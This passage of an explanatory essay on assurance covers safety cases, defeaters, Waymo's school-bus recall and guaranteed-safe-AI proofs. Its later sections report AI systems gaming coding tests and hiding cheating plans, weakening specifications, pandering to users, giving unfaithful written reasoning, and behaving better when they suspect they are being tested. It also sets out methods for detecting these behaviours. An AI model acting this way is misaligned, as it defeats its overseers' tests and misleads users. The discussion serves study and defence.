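By mid-January, the Austin school district had counted 24 violations, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall was adequate. Most of the incidents it was considering had happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

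Waymo restricted its cars on the day of the flood, but it kept them running near school buses while it worked on the software. The school district had suggested that Waymo stop operating around schools when children were arriving and leaving. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman criticises the company for exposing children to an avoidable danger after at least two failed attempts to fix it.

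### A safety case for one assumption

By this stage a company may have proofs, simulations, trials and field records covering different parts of the problem. A *safety case* combines them into a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. It consists of claims, which are statements that may be true or false; evidence, such as test results; and arguments, which are the reasons the evidence or lower-level claims support the claim above them.

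For the level crossing, the main claim might be that the gate is down whenever a train is in the crossing. It depends on the lower-level claims that the controller satisfies its specification (S), that the gate closes within 10 seconds, and that trains approach at under 20 metres per second.

Suppose the engineers want to support the claim about speed. They record 30,000 trains over ten months, and none is too fast. The formula for failure-free tests lets them be 95% confident that fewer than one train in 10,000 is too fast, if future trains resemble these. At 100 trains a day, that limit would still allow about one dangerously fast train every 100 days.

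More recording would help only slowly, so the engineers change the design. They move the sensor from 200 metres to 400 metres before the crossing, which gives the gate enough time for any train travelling at under 40 metres per second. They can now write a stronger case:

| | |
|---|---|
| **Claim** | Every train approaches at under 40 metres per second |
| **Argument** | Only approved types of train use the line, and none of them can go that fast there |
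| **Evidence** | The list of approved types, tests of their top speeds, and the 30,000 recorded speeds, all below 20 metres per second |
| **Possible objection** | The railway might approve a faster type of train |
| **Answer** | Nobody can approve a new type until an engineer has rechecked the crossing |
| **Possible objection** | The speed recorder might give readings that are too low |
| **Answer** | Engineers compared it with the satellite positions of 200 trains |

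The evidence no longer depends only on the absence of fast trains in the past. The case also shows that the railway's approved list needs monitoring, because a change to it could make the claim false.

### Assurance 2.0 and defeaters

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) define assurance as justifying claims about a system so that it is rational to believe them and later experience is very likely to confirm them. They call their strict method for building such justifications Assurance 2.0.

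In many safety cases, the lower-level claims only make the main claim more likely. Bloomfield and Rushby want each step of the argument to be deductive, just as Jackson required R to follow deductively from E and S. At the crossing, "no recorded train was too fast" does not entail "no train will be too fast". The engineers would have to add the claim that future trains will be like the recorded ones, and somebody could then ask whether that is true of new types of train.

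Evidence can never prove a claim about the world, so it is judged by how strongly it supports the claim. One suggested measure is the likelihood ratio. By this measure, a test that the system would pass whether or not the claim was true adds nothing to the safety case, however much the test cost.

The most distinctive part of the method is its use of *defeaters*, which are stated reasons why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient. The two objections in the table are examples. Engineers record each defeater in the safety case and investigate it. They may refute it with further argument and evidence, which others can challenge in turn. If the engineers can't refute it, they have to change the system, weaken the claim, or keep the defeater as a residual doubt and argue that the risk is small enough to accept.

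Another defeater for the level crossing shows why this is useful. Because the sensor is now further away, the gate stays down for longer, and impatient drivers may steer round it. This casts doubt on whether the crossing is safe, but not on the claims about train speeds or the gate being down. Nothing in the table answers that doubt, so somebody has to go and watch the drivers.

The aim is what Bloomfield and Rushby call *indefeasible* confidence, meaning that the engineers have looked so thoroughly for defeaters that they do not expect new information to change their minds. This standard is demanding but falls short of certainty, and nobody can prove that a search for objections is complete. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby therefore judge a case by its logic, the probability of its claims, how it stands up to challenge and the risks that remain.

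Suppose engineers had to defend the claim that a car will stay stopped while a school bus has its stop arm out. A good defeater would be that something other than the rule about priority vehicles might make the car move. To answer it, the engineers would have to list everything that can release a stopped car, including remote assistants. Bloomfield and Rushby note that serious failures often result from drawing a system's boundary too narrowly, around the mechanism and its immediate surroundings. In this case, a boundary around the car would have left out the remote assistant in Michigan.

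### Do safety cases encourage confirmation bias?

Nancy Leveson, the developer of STPA, made the best-known objection to safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argued that asking engineers to make a case for a system's safety invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what people already believe and explain away evidence that doesn't. In her view, engineers should try to show that the system is unsafe, which is the purpose of a hazard analysis. She also found little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents.

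The loss of a British military aircraft provides some support for this. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Engineers had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. The people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and they treated the work as paperwork.

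Supporters of safety cases can reply that the bias comes from people's beliefs and incentives, not from the format. Perkin-Elmer's engineers explained away readings from two instruments that showed Hubble's mirror was the wrong shape, even though they were not writing a safety case. A written argument at least gives outsiders something to challenge. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and clearer, and rename them "risk cases" so that people would think about danger.

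Bloomfield and Rushby respond by making the search for objections part of the job. With defeaters, an engineer can make progress by finding a reason the system might be unsafe, as Leveson wanted. Defeaters also fit well with STPA, because each way of causing harm that STPA uncovers is a possible defeater.

This is a good reply to the claim that safety cases *must* encourage confirmation bias, but it doesn't show that defeaters prevent it in practice. A team in a hurry could list only the objections it knows how to answer, and the result would look more thorough than a case with no defeaters. The Nimrod's safety case could have included "the aircraft may not be safe just because it has flown for 30 years" and refuted it in a sentence. The method probably needs reviewers who did not build the system and who gain something by finding faults in it. A fair test would plant mistakes in some safety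 cases and compare how many of them reviewers find with and without defeaters.

### Who decides that the remaining doubt is acceptable

Even a good safety case leaves some doubt, and somebody has to decide whether that doubt is small enough. Bloomfield and Rushby give the main responsibility to "risk owners", the organisations that have to understand and control the hazards, and expect regulators to assess their work. In practice, arrangements vary widely. The operator of a British offshore oil platform cannot start work until a regulator accepts its safety case. NHTSA mostly acts once vehicles are on the road, through investigations and recalls.

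Arizona did even less before the death in Tempe. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the state's committee to oversee self-driving cars met only twice, and that the state had collected no information from the companies that it could use to monitor their safety. In effect, Uber decided for everyone who used the roads how much doubt was acceptable.

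ISO 21448 defines an unreasonable risk as one that is unacceptable according to "valid societal moral concepts". This is a moral judgement, but the definition does not specify whose. The standard mentions several grounds on which a company might base its criterion, such as comparing the risk with existing traffic statistics or reducing it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". In British practice, that means until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth.

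These grounds can lead to different answers in the school bus case. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer said that the company's cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board also looked at how often human drivers pass school buses. Human drivers are not a high standard, since five other vehicles passed the same bus in the incident on 12 January. According to the recall report, no collisions had resulted from the fault.

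But the comparison with human drivers does not show that the risk was as low as reasonably practicable. Keeping the cars away from schools for a few hours a day would have reduced the risk immediately, and Waymo could have estimated the cost. Koopman's point about transferring risk from one group to another also suggests that a good overall record is a weak answer to a parent whose child is crossing in front of the bus.

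Waymo's own committees decided on the fix, the recall and whether to keep driving. The Austin school district, whose pupils were exposed to the risk, asked the company more than once to stay off the roads at the start and end of the school day. In January 2026 the district was still looking for a legal way to make Waymo comply.

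## Proofs of safety for AI systems

Trials, monitoring and field records show how a system has behaved so far. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that such evidence will not be enough for the most capable AI systems, because nobody can test every situation they will meet. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, but users found ways round its safety precautions within a day of its release. The paper calls for developers to prove that an AI system will stay within agreed limits, as well as testing it.

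### A world model, a safety specification and a verifier

A proposal called *guaranteed safe AI* requires two mathematical descriptions. The *world model* describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and the *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then produces a certificate, ideally a proof, that the system will meet the specification if the world model is right.

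Suppose an AI system decides when to lower the gate at the level crossing. In the world model, trains travel at less than 20 metres per second and the gate takes 10 seconds to come down. The safety specification requires the gate to be down whenever a train is in the crossing. To keep road traffic moving, the AI proposes lowering the gate only when a train is 150 metres away. A train at nearly 20 metres per second would arrive in about 7.5 seconds, so the verifier rejects the plan. It accepts 250 metres, which leaves at least 12.5 seconds.

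This is Jackson's entailment *E*, *S* ⊢ *R* under other names:

| Guaranteed safe AI | Counterpart in Jackson's scheme |
|---|---|
| World model | Environment assumptions (E) |
| What the AI system does, such as lowering the gate at 250 metres | Behaviour that a specification (S) would describe |
| Safety specification | Requirement (R) |
| Certificate | Proof that R follows |

A "safety specification" describes the world rather than the machine's inputs and outputs, so the name is a little confusing. Dalrymple and colleagues define it this way because they want to verify outcomes, such as whether anyone gets hurt, and that is impossible without some description of the world.

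The certificate guarantees safety only if the description it relies on is accurate. Even though the proof contains no mistake, a train at 30 metres per second would reach the crossing before the gate was down.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building each part. A world model might be a neural network that nobody understands, a set of causal models that experts have audited, or a description derived from the laws of physics. Verifiers range from improvised tests to a proof short enough for a person to read. A few hundred lines of code are enough to check a formal proof, however complex the AI system that found it, so people can rely on the proof without trusting the system.

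### What became of Safeguarded AI

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has tried to put the idea into practice. Its programme, first directed by David Dalrymple, has a budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA's 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could help run systems such as power grids under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would persuade people to let powerful AI act only through a "gatekeeper" that verified the AI's actions.

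In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI systems for this work. General-purpose models had improved faster than Dalrymple expected, and in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) he explained that they would probably gain many of the necessary skills without ARIA's help. The agency moved £18 million into tools for modelling and proof. It later dropped a planned funding call for physical applications and concentrated on cybersecurity, and Nora Ammann took over as director. In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

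Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start. An American project had already shown that verified components, including the seL4 kernel, could withstand sustained expert attacks on real systems such as a helicopter. The world model is also easier to write, because engineers can describe exactly which messages might reach a firewall, but not everything that drivers might do at a level crossing.

As AI takes over the search for proofs, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on "the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people have to understand and audit. The programme therefore also funds tools that help people state their goals and show them edge cases and hidden assumptions. One of its teams interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains. This work is validation, and it becomes a larger share of what remains as proofs get easier to produce.

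Dalrymple also hopes that proof checkers will help train better AI models, because a model cannot satisfy a checker just by passing a few test cases. But a model may still satisfy the checker by weakening the specification, as some did in the *Spec-Harness* study, so somebody has to finalize the specification before the model starts.

### Can a world model be good enough?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, one of the most substantial critiques of the proposal, Andrew Dickson argues that proofs about the physical world will only ever apply to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of it. One of his examples is the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers had a guarantee that its software would run as designed, but no proof that the spacecraft would land safely.

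*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply from the proposal's supporters, accepts that every model is imperfect but points out that a model can be inexact and still true. The crossing's world model could specify only that trains travel below 40 metres per second. If the AI lowered the gate when a train was 400 metres away, the proof would cover every train below that speed.

This addresses the complaint that models are approximate, but somebody still has to find out from the railway whether 40 metres per second is high enough.

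A world model can also be so cautious that no useful system can be proved safe. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people by allowing for a range of behaviour and requiring the proof to hold for all of it. If the world model for the care-home door allows residents to tell strangers their passwords, no lock that opens for a valid password can pass. This result is useful because it shows the designers how much the door's security depends on the residents. But to get a certificate, they must either change the lock or make an assumption about the residents and check that it is true.

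Another defence is to compare the world model's predictions with events while the system runs, and hand control to a simpler backup if they diverge. This works only if the warning comes early enough. At the crossing, a sensor 250 metres away would detect the fast train 8.3 seconds before it arrived, too late for a gate that needs 10 seconds.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system could endanger humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, so if such systems are possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. This inference seems hasty, because an attacker needs to predict the result of only one plan, whereas a proof of safety has to cover every action that the verifier might approve. The paper argues more convincingly that every method of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs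 explicit so that people can challenge them.

### Starting data and short guarantees

Dickson also argues that a proof about the world would need detailed and complete data about its starting state. Supporters of such proofs reply that knowing a limit is often enough. For example, to prove that the gate closes in time, engineers need to know the train's maximum speed, not the position of every passenger.

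Dickson's essay claims that predicting how dangerous a virus is would require simulating an entire body, molecule by molecule. A reply to the essay proposes comparing each protein that the virus makes with each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair would let the virus into a cell, the virus cannot infect anyone. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and the wider defence system that the reply bases on it is beyond current technology.

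This answers the question about data well because it replaces an impossible measurement with a long but finite list of comparisons. Engineers would still have to validate the list of surface proteins and the predictions about how they interact. They would also have to ask whether "does not infect humans" is the right requirement, since a virus that destroyed wheat would meet it.

Dickson expects any guarantees to last only for short periods. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula that shows why time matters. If the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that is safe according to the model will be safe in reality for *n* steps with probability at least

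(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 1 in 1,000, the guaranteed probability is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. The proof does not supply ε, so engineers have to estimate it from evidence about the world.

Supporters of safety proofs think guarantees that cover only a short period can still be useful. In one design, the verifier checks only that a trusted backup could still recover after the AI's next two steps. A self-driving car's AI could then choose any move that left the backup able to stop the car safely, and the verifier would repeat the check continually. This design makes the proof much easier, but the world model must still accurately predict how quickly the car can stop on a wet road.

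### Known physics and provable designs

Some supporters hope to base world models on physics. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that physics is unfinished, but they cite the physicist Sean Carroll and think current theories are completely accurate in some conditions, including those in which today's AI systems operate. If engineers derived a world model from these theories and required the system to stay within those conditions, no surprise in the laws of nature could invalidate the proof.

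Even if this is right, the laws are only part of E. Nobody can work out from physics alone whether residents share passwords. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly point out that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that physics does not supply. The calculations would also be immense.

Engineers design a bridge from the measured strength of its materials and from rules that have worked for other bridges. A computer could prove that a new design follows those rules, but engineers learned to trust the rules through experience. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had better theories.

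Supporters also argue that engineers can prove systems safe even though no method can decide whether an arbitrary program is safe. Engineers can design systems to make proofs easy, and refuse to run anything an AI system produces unless it comes with a proof. This is a good argument about verification, but it helps less with validation, because the engineers who design the crossing's controller do not control whether drivers steer round its gate.

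### Who writes the safety specification?

Even with a perfect world model, developers would still have to specify which outcomes are acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. "Harm" has no agreed boundary, and whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who receives it. Developers could use a measurable substitute, but an AI system that optimises the substitute may find ways to satisfy it while still doing harm.

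The reply to critics recommends more modest specifications, which state only what must not happen in a particular setting. AI tools could help by producing surprising cases that a draft specification allows. The reply also notes that other approaches to AI safety require a specification too, though it is often less explicit.

The supporters of guaranteed safe AI do not consider it promising for chatbots, or for problems that depend on what individual people do. They recommend it where the science is solid, for example in managing electrical grids. Limiting it this way removes much of the disagreement with Dickson, but also leaves out the kind of AI that most people use.

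Even for software, where the proposal looks most practical, the specification can inherit mistakes from existing code. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could replace existing programs with verified ones, inferring each program's purpose from its code. If an old program unlocked a door whenever the password field was empty, the AI might treat this as intended and prove that the new program does the same.

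Most of the dispute concerns validation:

| Objection | Reply | What is in question |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs describe a model, not the world | Use a cautious model and monitor it | Validation: is E true? |
| Complete starting data is unavailable | Limits are often enough | Validation: are the limits right? |
| Guarantees will cover only short periods | Check repeatedly and keep a backup | Mostly verification |
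| Nobody can tell whether this machine is the one in the proof | Use cryptography and tamper-resistant hardware | Verification: does the physical machine behave as described? |
| Formal specifications will miss what people mean by "safe" | Specify less, and let people inspect it | Validation: does R express the purpose? |

Supporters of safety proofs have better answers on verification than on validation, and AI's progress has since strengthened those answers. Dickson had already accepted that AI would probably help with proofs. He expected modelling and specification to be harder, and Ammann's revised plan now puts much of its effort into both.

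### How the Singapore Consensus separates the two

Broader plans for AI safety research use the same distinction. In April 2025, more than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss research priorities. The resulting document, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), defines validation and verification with versions of Boehm's two questions. It groups specification and validation under defining the system's purpose and treats verification separately. According to the document, formal verification gives a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions".

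The chapter on verification by Song and colleagues opens by asking whether the system meets its specification, with "behave as desired" in brackets, as if the two meant the same. Elsewhere they make clear that the two differ. In one example, an AI system found ways to pass the tests for its programming tasks without solving the problems. When the developer trained it not to make plans to cheat, it learned to hide them. Song and colleagues want researchers to attack specifications as well as finished systems, to find loopholes before an AI system does.

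In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) also separate verification from validation and are cautious about both. They consider methods that give numerical guarantees impractical for the most advanced models at present, and they call it "fundamentally challenging" to validate that a specification will have the intended effects on society. One of their examples is a chatbot that learns to pander to users because it is trained on their approval, a kind of behaviour they link to mental health crises and suicides. A proof that the chatbot maximised approval would have confirmed that it did what its training rewarded, without showing that it was safe for users.

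### Alignment failures as specification errors

Hollander, who recommended random scenario testing for self-driving cars, argued in 2026 that many failures of AI *alignment* resemble ordinary bugs. An AI system is aligned, as the term is used here, if it reliably does what the people responsible for it intend. Often it fails because it does what they told it to do in a situation where that is wrong and which nobody had foreseen. Testers can find such errors, and developers can then correct the specification.

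If a medical AI learns from patients' ratings and starts prescribing antibiotics to everyone who asks, its developers need a better specification. If the AI instead misses a rare disease that was absent from its training data, the specification may be fine, and Hollander would call the failure an implementation bug rather than a misalignment.

In the experience of Hollander, a testing specialist, specification errors cause far more failed projects and deaths than implementation bugs do. This impression is not based on a count of failures, but it fits cases such as the chatbot that panders to its users.

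Hollander is much less confident about AI systems that deliberately deceive their testers, and accepts that these may account for most of the risk. When testers of a car stop finding new faults, either the remaining risk is acceptable or their tests no longer reach the faults that remain. With a capable AI system, a third possibility is that the system has adapted to the tests.

To tell these apart, Hollander suggests testing versions saved during training. Testers would give each version pairs of situations that differ only in whether someone seems to be watching, and check whether the difference in behaviour grows from earlier to later versions. The method works only if deception develops gradually and the early versions cannot recognise the test. It would not remove the danger, so Hollander also wants developers to monitor and contain their systems.

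### Models that suspect they are in a test

Test pilots in a simulator know that a fault is coming, so their reactions are a poor guide to those of airline crews. AI models can also detect that they are being tested, and may behave better in tests than in real use. Bengio and colleagues report that when Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model's outputs frequently mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that its results were not reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned.

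Bengio and colleagues report that some of the most advanced AI systems have suspected they were being tested and behaved differently because of it. They consider it unclear how reliably future systems will recognise well-designed tests.

If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, passing tests can be much weaker evidence that it is well-behaved. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it never suspected a test, its chance of passing 100 in a row would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000. If it suspected 95% of them, it would misbehave in only 0.5% of tests, and its chance of passing all 100 would be 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 61%. A well-behaved model would always pass, so the likelihood ratio of a perfect score, comparing a well-behaved model with this one, would fall from about 38,000 to 1.7.

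Better test results also become harder to interpret. For example, a developer's new model could break the rules in 2% of tests, down from 20% for its predecessor, but mention more often that it might be in a test.

The improvement might reflect better behaviour, better recognition of tests, or both. The developer could compare the tests in which the new model's output said it might be a test with those in which it did not, but the lack of such a statement is weak evidence that the model did not recognise the test.

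Researchers know about these suspicions mainly because models write out some of their reasoning, but a model may notice a test without mentioning it. Bengio and colleagues warn that the written reasoning does not always show how a model reached its decision. Some models have given a logical argument for an answer they had taken from a hint they should not have used. Training that puts pressure on the written reasoning may also teach a model to disguise its reasoning.

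A proof would avoid this problem because it covers every situation in the world model, whether or not the AI recognises a test. This is one reason Dalrymple and colleagues wanted more than tests. Developers have no such proof for chatbots and other general-purpose models, so they must make their tests more realistic. Bengio and colleagues recommend removing the clues that reveal a test. Hollander suggests measuring progress by mixing test conversations with real ones and checking how well they can be told apart. A separate program could do the sorting, in case the model under test hid its ability to tell the difference.
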